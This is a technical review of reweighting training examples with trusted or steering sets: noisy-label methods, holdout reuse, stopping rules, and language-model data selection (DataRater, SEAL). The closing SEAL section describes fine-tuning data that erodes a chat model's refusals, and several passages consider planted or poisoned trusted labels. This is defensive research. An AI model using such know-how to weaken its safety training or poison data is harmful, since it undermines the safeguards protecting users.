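A very large $\mu$ makes the weights proportional to the dot products, not more uniform as the paper describes, because the algorithm solves for the weights before normalizing them. The description would be true if the weights had to add up to one while the penalty applied. For example, if two batches have gradient lengths of 1 and 10 and dot products of 0.5 and 5, then with $\lambda=1$ the normalized weights are 0.91 and 0.09 when $\mu=0.01$, but 0.09 and 0.91 when $\mu$ is huge. If all the batches have gradients of similar length, $\mu$ hardly matters, and it had no significant effect in the experiments.

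### Results with noisy labels

The table shows the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of two networks from the 2018 paper when half of the training labels are wrong. CifarNet is small, and Inception is more modern and was also trained on randomly altered copies of the images.

| Method | CifarNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.2% | 47.6% |
| New splits at every step | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Without normalization | 45.8% | 62.2% |
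| Without matching the label mix of the batches | 23.9% | 27.2% |

The gain is small for CifarNet and very large for Inception. Accuracy on the noisy training labels helps explain the difference. A model that recognized every image and memorized nothing would match about half of those labels. Inception matched 65% after ordinary training but 45% with the new method, so it had largely stopped memorizing. CifarNet still matched 89% with the new method. When the training labels were correct, the method lowered each network's test accuracy by less than half a point.

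The last row of the table shows a problem for small trusted sets. If the validation batch contains different classes from a training batch, their gradients have little in common, and the dot product is almost useless for judging label quality. On CIFAR-100, a trusted set of 100 images has only one image per class, so batches drawn from it can't match the training batches well.

Jenni and Favaro allow the same image to be used for validation at one step and training at another. They also tested keeping validation images out of training entirely and found no benefit. Accuracy tended to fall as the separate validation set grew, probably because fewer images were left to train on.

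With 40% uniform noise and a third network, their method reached 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and 59.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.6% and 44.9% for ordinary training. Ren and colleagues reached 86.9% and 61.3% with 1,000 trusted images, though on a different network. Much of the gain seems to come from regularization in general, because dropout, which switches off random units during training, reached 84.5% on CIFAR-10 alone.

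Noisy labels can steer the weights this well partly because, under uniform noise, the wrong labels of different images have little in common, so a gradient that helps the model memorize one of them rarely helps on another batch. There are also far more noisy labels than trusted ones. By the rule for symmetric losses, 50,000 labels, 40% of them wrong, carry about as much signal as 15,000 clean ones. The rule is only a rough guide here, because the method uses cross-entropy and also trains on the same labels.

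The argument fails when the errors are consistent, because the validation batch contains the same mistakes and learning them improves validation performance. In a more realistic test, Jenni and Favaro relabelled the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet with another network's predictions, which made 44% of the labels wrong. Their method raised accuracy from 50.8% to 52.7%. It also gained 0.8 points with the original labels, so a little over one point of the improvement seems to come from dealing with label errors.

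### What is lost without trusted labels

Zhang and Pfister (2021), in *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, also take the steering examples from the training data, but they try to pick correctly labelled ones. They score each example by how much its loss falls when the model takes a trial training step:

$$\text{score}=\text{loss before the step}-\text{loss after the step}$$

An example the model already fits scores low because its loss can't fall much further. A mislabelled example also tends to score low, at least early in training, because the rest of the data pulls the model away from the wrong label. At the end of each pass through the data, the method keeps the examples with the highest running averages, balanced by class, as the steering set for the next pass. In the noise experiments on CIFAR, this set had 2,000 images.

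With 40% uniform noise, the method reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.2% on CIFAR-100, far above the results of Ren and colleagues. But it also replaces some labels with the model's own predictions and trains on blends of two images. When Zhang and Pfister removed both, the method only matched that of Ren and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, and only with a large enough steering set. This still means that about 2,000 well-chosen noisy examples can replace a trusted set under uniform noise.

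For comparison, they also varied the size of the trusted set in Ren and colleagues' method. The original paper had done this only for flip noise. Accuracy dropped sharply with very few trusted images. Adding more soon stopped helping, and too many could reduce accuracy.

At 80% noise, the share of correct labels in the chosen steering set clearly fell, and so did accuracy. The method also did poorly when the labels were correct but some classes were rare. On CIFAR-100, with the most common class 50 times as frequent as the rarest, it reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 43.9% for ordinary training and 46.7% for Meta-Weight-Net with ten trusted images per class. A balanced trusted set provides information about the target that the training data lacks.

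Clean labels also made a large difference on real label errors. On Clothing1M, Jenni and Favaro reached 69.9% accuracy with noisy labels alone and 79.9% after fine-tuning on 50,000 clean ones. However a team sets the weights, it still needs some reliable labels to evaluate the model.

### Hard examples steer better than easy ones

Some examples may be more useful than others for setting the weights, which a random split ignores. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024) tested this in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*. They first trained an ordinary classifier and computed each training example's margin, which is the probability of its label minus the highest probability of any other class. They then held out up to 10% of the data to set the weights, choosing the examples with the highest margins (easy), those with the lowest (hard), or a random selection. The weights came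 from a network that takes the image as input, so unlike Meta-Weight-Net it can give different weights to two images with the same loss.

A fourth version trains a second network to hold out examples on which the classifier does badly, and trains the weighting network to lower the loss on those examples. The table shows test accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Easy | Random | Hard | Learned |
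|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.5% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 74.2% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Car models | 80.3% | 80.2% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Pet breeds | 92.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| Eye disease | 90.7% | 89.9% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

In these five tests, using hard examples to guide the reweighting scored 1.6 to 2.1 points higher than using easy ones, and 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than using random ones. On ImageNet, using random examples was worse than not reweighting at all. The learned split takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.4 times for the version that first trains a classifier to find the hard examples.

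A likely reason is that the model soon fits the easy examples, whose gradients then fall close to zero and barely affect the weights. If 80 of 100 trusted images are easy, the other 20 mostly determine the weights. An MAE outer loss would probably cancel this advantage because it gives hard examples very little influence.

### Are the hard examples mislabelled?

A low margin means that the classifier disagrees with the label, and one common reason is that the label is wrong. Suppose a large set of 50,000 has 2% wrong labels, and 90% of those fall among the 5,000 hardest examples. Then 900 of the 5,000 are mislabelled, or 18%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the same calculation gives 4,500 out of 5,000, and almost the whole steering set is mislabelled. (A classifier that has memorized its training data gives wrong labels high margins too, so the ranking then fails in a different way.)

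Jain and colleagues acknowledge that choosing low-margin examples isn't competitive when label noise is very high. They also tried holding out only the examples that the first classifier got wrong, which are harder still, and accuracy was 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than with the learned split on four datasets. Wrong labels may partly explain this, though the restriction also changes the size of the steering set.

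With moderate noise, the learned split beat the best competing method. The margin was 1.5 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, concentrated on images that are easy to confuse, and about 0.9 points on Clothing1M.

Hard examples with reliable labels are safer. Jain and colleagues used part of ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and sculptures of ImageNet objects, to reweight ImageNet training data. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.1% on ordinary photographs and from 46.1% to 49.1% on other images from ImageNet-R. When they added the same images to the training data instead, accuracy was lower, at 74.9% and 47.4%.

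A weighting network guided by reliable labels can also learn to tell hard examples from noisy ones. Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024) tested this in *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, using simulated regression data in which they controlled both kinds of difficulty. The network gave higher weights to examples that were unusual in the training data but typical of the validation data, and lower weights to examples with noisier labels. The outer objective also included a term that rewards consistent predictions under dropout, so an ordinary trusted loss may not separate hard examples from noisy ones as well.

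This suggests that a team about to buy trusted labels should send hard examples to the expert, who then corrects the wrong labels before they affect training. But the team should evaluate the model on trusted labels from a random sample, because accuracy on hard examples will be far below accuracy on typical data.

### The reusable holdout

Even a separate judging set becomes less reliable with reuse, because each time the team changes a setting in response to a score, the next model depends a little on the held-out labels. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to slow this down. With it, the team never sees the held-out labels and can only ask for averages, such as a model's accuracy.

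1. Compute the average on the examples already in use (here, the steering set) and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the average from the steering set. The team learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise return the holdout average with noise added, and reduce a fixed budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, so no single held-out example can have much effect on what the team does next. The method can answer a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

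The guarantee is useless for a few hundred labels. For 100 questions, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires about 1.4 million held-out examples with the constants of Dwork and colleagues. If the team fixes all 100 questions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, requires only about 415.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that such bounds often fail to beat simply using fresh labels for each question. Their own improved bound, for a method that adds normal noise to every answer, also fails to beat it when samples are small. The table compares guarantees for ten questions and 300 held-out labels, at 95% confidence for all ten answers together.

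| Approach | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| Ten questions fixed in advance, all 300 labels for each | 10 points |
| Each question may depend on earlier answers, 30 fresh labels for each | 32 points |
| Each question may depend on earlier answers, all 300 labels with added noise | 62 points |

These are worst-case figures. With 5,000 examples, the most damaging questions that Rogers and colleagues could construct for Thresholdout caused far less error than the bound allows, so it probably works better than its guarantee. But it would still work poorly with small samples. Dwork and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.01, or 1 percentage point, and with 100 held-out labels the standard error is 4 points. Chance differences would exceed the threshold most of the time and soon exhaust the budget.

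Rogers and colleagues propose an alternative called Guess and Check. The team guesses a value and a margin of error, and the algorithm checks the guess against the holdout. If the guess passes, the team learns nothing else. If it fails, the algorithm gives an answer from the holdout and requires wider margins from then on. With 300 held-out labels and Hoeffding's inequality for the check, the margin must be at least 9 points for the first question and 12 for the tenth, provided every guess passes. These margins are much smaller than 32 or 62 points. However, scores from the steering set are poor guesses because they are too high whenever the weights have overfitted. The team would need rotation or additional labels to produce better ones.

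None of these methods can stop the reweighting itself from overfitting the trusted set, which it uses thousands of times. With a few hundred labels, it is simpler to list a few settings in advance and score each once.

### How many labels go into tuning

Methods often use more clean labels than the stated size of their trusted set. Bao and colleagues used 400, with 200 in the trusted set and another 200 for tuning. Konstantinov and Lampert cross-validated on the trusted set, so they needed no extra clean labels.

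Jenni and Favaro's method needs no trusted labels for training, but they compared batch sizes, numbers of batches and penalty strengths by accuracy on clean test images (CIFAR-10 has 10,000). A team without such a test set couldn't make these comparisons.

Jain and colleagues let the competing methods that don't train on the held-out data tune on it, using 5,000 labels for CIFAR-100 and 13,000 for a 100-class version of ImageNet. They found that the settings from ordinary training were good enough for their own method. Zhang and Pfister kept most settings the same across tasks, and varying them on CIFAR-100 changed accuracy by about two points at most.

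With 100 trusted labels, a two-point difference is half a standard error, even with rotation. A team with so few labels should therefore copy its settings from a similar published task, use all 100 labels to reweight the training data, and use rotation once to check whether reweighting beats ordinary training.

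## Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025: when to stop updating the weights

Bao and colleagues showed that overfitting can grow with the number of outer and inner steps, so one remedy is to stop early. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* gives a more specific reason to stop, proving under strong assumptions that reweighting first filters out the wrong labels but can later let them back in. This can happen because the weight updates depend on the model's errors on the trusted set, and a well-trained model makes almost no errors there.

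### The three phases

The theory uses free weights that start at 0.5, and cuts each weight back to the range 0 to 1 after every step. The setting is the one from the earlier two-class formula, where an example's error $u$ is the model's output $f(x)$ minus the label, +1 or −1. With a squared loss, the gradient of an example's loss is $u\nabla f(x)$, so the usual update $\alpha\beta\,\bar g\cdot g_i$ becomes

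$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\beta\;u_i\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m K(x_i,x_j)\,u_j,\qquad K(x_i,x_j)=\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$$

The similarity $K$ measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. Zhang and colleagues assume that $K$ is above some positive number $\gamma$ for two images of the same class and below $-\gamma$ for two images of different classes.

In the first phase, correctly labelled examples gain weight and mislabelled ones lose it, for the reason given earlier. Under this assumption, every trusted image moves the weights in the right direction. Each weight moves by at least $\alpha\beta\gamma$ per step, so with $\alpha\beta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the weights of correctly labelled examples reach 1 and those of mislabelled ones reach 0 within 100 steps. The model must stay close to its starting point during this phase, so the theorem requires a small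 inner step size $\alpha$ and an outer step size $\beta$ that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks.

In the second phase, the model trains only on correct labels. Its errors on the trusted images shrink, but its errors against the wrong labels grow because it is learning the true class of the mislabelled images. Suppose it outputs 0.9 times the true label for every image, and all similarities are 1 or −1. A correct example has an error of size 0.1, and a mislabelled one has an error of size 1.9. Multiplying each by the trusted error of 0.1 gives a push of 0.01 on the correct example and −0.19 on the mislabelled one, so the mislabelled examples keep a weight of zero.

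The third phase begins when the trusted errors become so small that the formula stops being a good guide to the update. The formula leaves out two effects. The algorithm computes the trusted gradient after a trial training step, not before it, and the similarities change as the network learns. Together they add a term $e$:

$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\beta\;u_i\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m K(x_i,x_j)\,u_j+e\right)$$

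The size of $e$ is of order $\alpha+d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the network, so halving the second term takes a network 16 times as wide. Once the trusted errors have fallen to this level, $e$ can determine the sign of the update. Correct examples then have errors near zero, so their weights hardly move. The effect of $e$ is largest on mislabelled examples, which have errors near 2, and a weight of zero can only go up.

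The theorem's guarantee ends at this point, but the theorem does not show that wrong labels must regain weight. In an experiment with two classes of MNIST digits, Zhang and colleagues saw all three phases. Late in training, the weights of the mislabelled images drifted slowly to slightly above zero. They warn that even this small drift can lead the model to overfit the wrong labels.

### What changes with a small or noisy trusted set

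The proof requires a very wide, fully connected network, two classes, a squared loss and correct trusted labels. The similarity condition is also so strong that, if it held exactly, one trusted image would be enough to move every weight in the right direction. A team therefore can't use the theorem to decide how many trusted images to buy.

Zhang and colleagues show that a weaker condition also works. If the trusted errors average to nearly zero, similarities only have to be above some constant within a class and below it between classes. Their MNIST measurements fit this weaker condition, but the requirement on average error can easily fail when the trusted set is small.

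Suppose similarity is 1.0 within a class and 0.8 between classes, and the trusted set has ten images. With five images of each class, the average push on a mislabelled image's weight is −0.1 at the start of training. With six images labelled +1 and four labelled −1, the push on an image wrongly labelled +1 is $(6\times0.8-4\times1.0)/10=0.08$, so it gains weight. A random draw of ten images from two equally common classes is uneven about three times in four. Balancing the trusted set by class fixes this at the start, but the errors also have to stay balanced during training, and in a small set one hard image can unbalance them.

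Wrong trusted labels do more damage the longer training continues. As the model learns the true classes, its errors on correctly labelled trusted images shrink towards 0, while its errors on the mislabelled ones grow towards 2. If a share $q$ of the trusted labels is wrong and the model outputs $p$ times the true label everywhere, the pushes on the weights are

$$(1-p)(1-2q-p)\ \text{ for a correct example,}\qquad -(1+p)(1-2q-p)\ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

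| Model output $p$ | Correct example, all trusted labels right | Wrong example, all trusted labels right | Correct example, 10% of trusted labels wrong | Wrong example, 10% of trusted labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.02 | −0.002 | 0.38 |

Both pushes change sign when $p$ passes $1-2q$. This happens at an output of 0.8 if 10% of the trusted labels are wrong, and at 0.98 if one in 100 is wrong or planted. The reversal doesn't depend on the extra term $e$, so a wider network or smaller steps wouldn't prevent it. A team should stop updating the weights earlier when the trusted labels are noisier.

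### Meta-Weight-Net at its last and best epochs

The strongest evidence that stopping matters is in a table in the paper's appendix. Zhang and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net, the small weighting function of Shu and colleagues, and recorded test accuracy after the last epoch (pass through the data) and after the best one. "Flip" here means that the mislabeled examples in each class are all given the label of one other class, usually a similar one.

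| Noise | Last epoch | Best epoch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 85.8% | 91.2% | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 74.5% | 85.6% | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 77.8% | 88.6% | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 63.0% | 67.5% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 46.5% | 58.2% | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 45.3% | 53.4% | 8.1 |

The paper doesn't state which data was used to pick the best epoch. If it was the test set, the middle column overstates what a team could achieve. The bias from chance alone is probably small. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so even the best of 120 equally good epochs would score less than a point above its true accuracy. Most of the difference therefore comes from a much better model that existed earlier in the run.

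Finding that model without 10,000 labelled test images is harder. With 100 tuning labels, the difference between two epochs would have a standard error of roughly 4 points, as in the earlier comparison of two settings. A team would usually notice a fall of 11 points, but could easily miss one of 4.5.

The table also doesn't show whether the fall came from overfitting the large set or the trusted set. The fall is about twice as large at 50% uniform noise as at 20%, which suggests that the model was memorizing wrong labels in the large set. The small weighting function also had little capacity to overfit 2,000 trusted images. Repeating the comparison with correct labels in the large set would help to separate the two causes.

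### Why a small positive weight may not be enough

Meta-Weight-Net's sigmoid can bring a weight close to zero but never to exactly zero. This could matter because of a result that Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. If a network is large enough to fit every label and the weights settle at positive values, long training leads to almost the same model as empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training with equal weights.

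A linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, shows the reason. Image A has features (1, 0, 0) and the correct label +1. Image B has features (0, 1, 0) and the wrong label −1. With a squared loss and a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fraction $0.1w$ of the remaining error on an image with weight $w$. Halving the error takes about 7 steps for A with a weight of 1, and about 700 steps for B with a weight of 0.01. But the parameters still converge to (1, −1, 0), as they would with equal weights. Lowering B's weight changes this result only if the weight is exactly zero, in which case the parameters converge to (1, 0, 0).

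The general proof for linear models works the same way. Every training step moves the parameters along some combination of the training inputs. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, training can reach only one point that fits every label, whatever positive weights the examples have. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models, and the effect of the weights on the result shrinks as width grows. In linear classification with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction doesn't depend on the weights.

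Zhang and colleagues reply that Zhai and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to their method. The theorem requires weights to settle at positive values, and clipping brings the weights of mislabeled examples to exactly zero. They also point out that the earlier analysis leaves out the effect of the trusted set. The reply holds only as long as the clipped weights stay at zero. They may not in the third phase, and if a mislabeled example's weight settles at 0.01, the theorem applies again.

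The objection therefore also applies to any penalty that keeps every weight positive. Weight decay on the logits pulls each weight towards 0.5, and a normal prior centred on equal weights rarely lets a weight reach zero. With either penalty, a very large network trained to the end might still memorize the wrong labels, only later. A team using either penalty should stop training early or set all weights below some cutoff to zero.

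Weight decay on the model can also help, but only if it is strong. Zhai and colleagues showed that if the regularized model can still reach a training loss of $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$. They illustrated this with a linear model and six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. With a penalty strength of 0.1, two reweighting methods and ordinary training all converged to the same parameters. With a strength of 10 they didn't, but the model no longer fitted the training data.

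The theorem assumes very long training, and the result can differ when training stops early. In the two-image example, after 100 steps the model has removed more than 99.9% of its error on A but less than 10% of its error on B. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting with early stopping can beat ordinary training on some easy tasks. They add that earlier work found no significant gain in real applications, but that work studied shifts between training and test data, not wrong labels.

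### A plateau, a tuning set or a freeze

Zhang and colleagues don't test a stopping rule, but their theory suggests one. The second phase ends when the trusted loss levels off, so a team could stop updating the weights then, for example when the loss has fallen by less than 1% over five epochs. This rule needs no extra labels. It also suits noisy trusted labels, because in the formula above the trusted loss reaches its minimum at $p=1-2q$, which is where the pushes change sign. A rule that requires the loss to be close to zero might never stop the run.

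Watching for a plateau in the trusted loss won't reveal overfitting to the trusted set, however, because the loss keeps falling while the model gets worse. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, give an extreme example. They use 1,000 trusted images to train a second network that corrects labels instead of reweighting examples. In one version, the trusted loss also updates the main model directly. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the trusted loss converged well, but test accuracy was only 68%, compared with 86% for the original method. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 68% for all uniform noise rates from 0% to 80%, which suggests that the model learned very little from the large set.

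A tuning set would reveal this kind of failure, but it would require setting aside some labels. Checking every ten epochs is probably enough. A team without spare labels could find a stopping epoch by holding out each part of the trusted set in turn, then use that epoch in a final run with the whole set.

Freezing means fixing the weights at some point and continuing to train the model. The trusted set then has no further influence, so the weights can't overfit it any further, and the model still trains for the full schedule. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, provide indirect evidence for freezing. They generated 500 training points in two clusters that follow different linear rules, and 100 trusted points from only one of the clusters. The weights always summed to one.

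Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the weights favoured the right cluster and were still spread over many of its points. A model trained to completion with these weights was accurate. But the model being trained alongside the weights converged only after nearly all the weight had moved to a few points. Freezing the weights in the middle of the run would have avoided this.

Ivanova and Ablin trace the problem to weights that change much faster than the model, whereas Zhang and colleagues need fast weights for their guarantee. The likely reason for the difference is that Ivanova and Ablin's weights must add up to one. An example then gains weight only if its push is above the weighted average, which rises as weaker examples drop out. Zhang and colleagues clip each weight separately, so all the correct examples can reach 1 together.

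The range of workable speeds can still be wide. In a second experiment, Ivanova and Ablin trained a linear model on 8,000 MNIST digits, 90% of them mislabelled. When the outer step size was between 0.1 and 100 times the inner one, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on only the 800 correctly labelled digits. Below this range the weights had hardly moved by the end of the run, and above it they concentrated on very few images. But training took about a thousand times as long to converge at the slow end of the range as at the fast end, so a team can't simply update the weights very slowly to be safe.

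Whether freezing works in a large network depends on which weights the team freezes. If the wrong labels have weights of exactly zero, the model can train for as long as the team likes without memorizing them. If they have small positive weights, as with a sigmoid, the model will eventually memorize them, so the team also needs to stop training early. Freezing also permanently excludes any correct example whose weight is zero, which happens more often when the trusted set is small.

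The weights can also be frozen gradually, by shrinking the outer step sizes. Nguyen and Ta prove that if the step sizes shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, the model still converges, in the sense that the gradient of the outer objective with respect to the model's parameters goes to zero. With step sizes of $a/t^2$, for instance, all the steps after the first 100 add up to less than 1% of the total. With the $a/t$ schedule in Bao and colleagues' theory, steps 101 to 10,000 add up to almost as much as the first 100. Nguyen and Ta's proof is for label correction and doesn't cover accuracy on new examples.

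### Replacing errors with similarity

Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that should require less care about when to stop. It keeps the similarities from the update formula but drops the errors, so the weight updates don't shrink as the model fits the trusted set. It also needs no meta-gradient. It handles each training example as follows.

1. Take the features from the network's second-to-last layer, and subtract the average features of the trusted set.
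2. Compute the dot product of the example's features with those of each trusted example.
3. Average these similarities by class, and subtract the second-highest class average from all of them, so that only the most similar class keeps a positive average.
4. Multiply the similarity to each trusted example by 1 if the labels agree, and by $-1/(C-1)$ if they don't, where $C$ is the number of classes.
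5. Add up the results, move the weight in that direction, and clip it to between 0 and 1.

(The published algorithm subtracts the sum in step 5, which would lower the weights of correct examples. This looks like a misprint.)

If every class has the same number of trusted examples, the subtraction in step 3 cancels out in the sum, and the push is proportional to the example's average similarity to trusted examples with the same label. A photograph of a dog with average similarities of 0.9 to dogs, −0.2 to cats and −0.7 to trucks gains weight if its label is "dog" and loses weight if its label is "cat" or "truck". If its similarities were 0.9, 0.3 and −1.2, it would gain weight even with the label "cat". The values in step 4 are defaults, and Zhang and colleagues suggest changing them during training. Reducing the $1/(C-1)$ towards zero would bring the push for "cat" down to zero as well.

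They tested the method with 2,000 trusted examples, or 200 per class on CIFAR-10 and 20 per class on CIFAR-100. FINE, a 2021 method for filtering out mislabelled examples, was the best of the earlier methods in all six settings of their main comparison.

| Noise | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | FINE | Similarity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 91.2% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 85.6% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
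| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 88.6% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 67.5% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 58.2% | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 53.4% | 61.7% | 73.2% |

On CIFAR-100 with flip noise, the similarity method improves on FINE by 11.5 points and on Meta-Weight-Net by almost 20. Part of the lead over FINE may come from the 2,000 trusted labels, which FINE doesn't use. On CIFAR-10, most of the method's advantage over Meta-Weight-Net disappears if Meta-Weight-Net stops at its best epoch. With 50% uniform noise, for example, the gap falls from 12.5 points to 1.4.

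The gains were smaller on real label errors. On Clothing1M, the method reached 74.2%, against 73.3% for the best alternative. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human annotation errors, it led by 1.8 points on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels and by 3.5 points on CIFAR-100.

Without the errors in the formula, wrong trusted labels should no longer gain influence as training goes on. With two balanced classes, a share $q$ of wrong trusted labels would multiply the average push by about $1-2q$ throughout training. But one planted image with very large features could dominate its class average, because nothing limits the length of a feature vector. Zhang and colleagues tested neither case and didn't try a trusted set smaller than 2,000. With a trusted set of 100 on CIFAR-100, each class average would depend on a single image.

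## Learned data weights for language models: DataRater and SEAL

Nearly all the experiments so far used small image classifiers. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same setup to language models, using very different amounts of data for the outer objective. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) scores pretraining text using a held-out part of the same corpus. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ranks fine-tuning examples by how well they fit with a large set of safe ones. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) chooses fine-tuning examples using a few samples of the target task, and reports overfitting.

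| Method | Steering set | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|
| DataRater | Part of the training corpus, size not given | A scoring network with 50 million parameters |
| SEAL | 112,000 instruction examples | 112,000 free scores |
| Metagradient descent | 57 or 23 task samples | 270,679 counts |

"Steering set" is a better name than "trusted set" here, because nobody has checked DataRater's held-out text. None of the three papers varies the size or quality of the steering set while keeping everything else fixed, so they leave untested how well these methods work with a smaller, noisier or manipulated one.

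### How DataRater scores text

A language model predicts each token, a short piece of text, from the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. DataRater uses this loss for both the inner and outer objectives. It trains the inner models on weighted sequences from one part of the corpus and measures their outer loss on a separate part. The goal is to learn the existing corpus faster, not to imitate cleaner text.

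The scoring network reads a whole sequence and outputs a number $s_i$. A softmax turns the scores in a batch into positive weights that add up to one:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This normalization changes the meta-gradient. Write $d_i=\bar g\cdot g_i$ for the usual dot product. If the scores were free and the model took one plain gradient step, the chain rule would give

$$s_i\ \leftarrow\ s_i+\alpha\beta\,w_i\Big(d_i-\sum_j w_j d_j\Big)$$

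A score therefore rises only if the sequence's dot product is above the weighted average for the batch. With equal weights and dot products of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the third sequence loses weight even though training on it would lower the outer loss.

Softmax doesn't cap individual weights. In a batch of 128, a sequence whose score is 5 higher than all the others gets 54% of the weight, which reduces the effective sample size to about 3.4.

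This matters less in the final training run, where Calian and colleagues use the scores only to filter. To discard 75% of the text, they score 512 sequences for each batch and train on the best 128 with equal weights. Discarded text gets a weight of exactly zero, so Zhai and colleagues' result about small positive weights doesn't apply to it.

### What limits overfitting in DataRater

The scoring network is a weighting function with 50 million parameters, compared with Meta-Weight-Net's 301, and it takes the text as input instead of a single loss. It can't score each sequence independently, but it can fit far more accidental patterns than Meta-Weight-Net can.

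Eight inner models with 400 million parameters each train alongside the scoring network. Each model produces its own update to the network, and the algorithm averages the eight updates. It also restarts the inner models periodically, so that the scores have to suit models at different stages of training. Calian and colleagues introduced these measures to stabilize the meta-gradient. The measures reduce the noise from any one model's starting point and data order, but all eight models use the same steering set, so averaging can't remove that set's sampling error or biases.

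The amount of steering text probably matters more. Each outer batch has 128 sequences, so each inner model draws about a million sequences over 8,000 outer steps. If few of these are repeats, the sampling error largely averages out, which it would not do with a small, fixed trusted set.

The meta-gradient also covers only the last two inner steps. Using four or eight gave very similar results, so there was no reason to use more compute on longer runs, which overfit more in the theory of Bao and colleagues.

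### Results on three corpora

Calian and colleagues trained a separate scoring network for each of three corpora. The best share to discard was larger for less filtered corpora: 75% for the Pile, 50% for C4/noclean and 10% for C4.

Filtering raised the score of a billion-parameter model trained on the Pile from 41.5% to 46.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages. The score rose by about two points on C4/noclean and half a point on C4. Across all corpora, model sizes and measures, filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons. Loss on separate validation text also fell for all three corpora, which is good evidence against severe overfitting of the steering set.

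At best, filtering reduced the computation needed to match an ordinary billion-parameter model by 46.6%. This figure accounts for scoring the text but not for training the scoring network, which takes 58.4% as much computation as training one such model. Even with the largest saving, the method reduces total computation only if the same scoring network is used for at least two models.

Filtering works even though the steering text contains the same kinds of junk as the training text, probably for the same reason that noisy labels can steer training in *Deep Bilevel Learning*. Garbled characters in one document don't help a model predict the garbled characters in another, so training on them barely lowers the outer loss. Boilerplate that recurs throughout a corpus does help the model predict other copies of it, so this objective gives no reason to discard it.

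In a separate test, Calian and colleagues used curated conversations to steer the choice of instruction-tuning data. The network then gave much more weight to forums, podcasts and similar text. The researchers warn that a steering set that underrepresents some groups could lead the method to discard text about those groups.

DataRater also chose the number and size of its inner models partly by scores on the benchmarks it reports. It used only C4/noclean for this choice, so the Pile and C4 are somewhat more independent tests, but all three datasets are evaluated on the same benchmarks.

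### SEAL and its safe set

Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. SEAL is meant to remove the fine-tuning examples that cause this. The inner objective is the weighted loss on the fine-tuning data, and the outer objective is the average loss on a safe set. SEAL learns a separate score for each example, and a softmax over the whole dataset turns the scores into weights.

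SEAL avoids unrolled differentiation by training two copies of the model.

1. Train the first copy on the safe loss times $1-\gamma$ plus the weighted fine-tuning loss times $\gamma$.
2. Train the second copy on the weighted fine-tuning loss alone.
3. For each fine-tuning example, subtract the second copy's loss from the first's. If the result is positive, fitting the safe set makes the example harder to fit, so lower its score.

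Shen and colleagues call $\gamma$ a penalty strength, but it only controls how closely the algorithm solves the inner problem. Nothing penalizes uneven weights.

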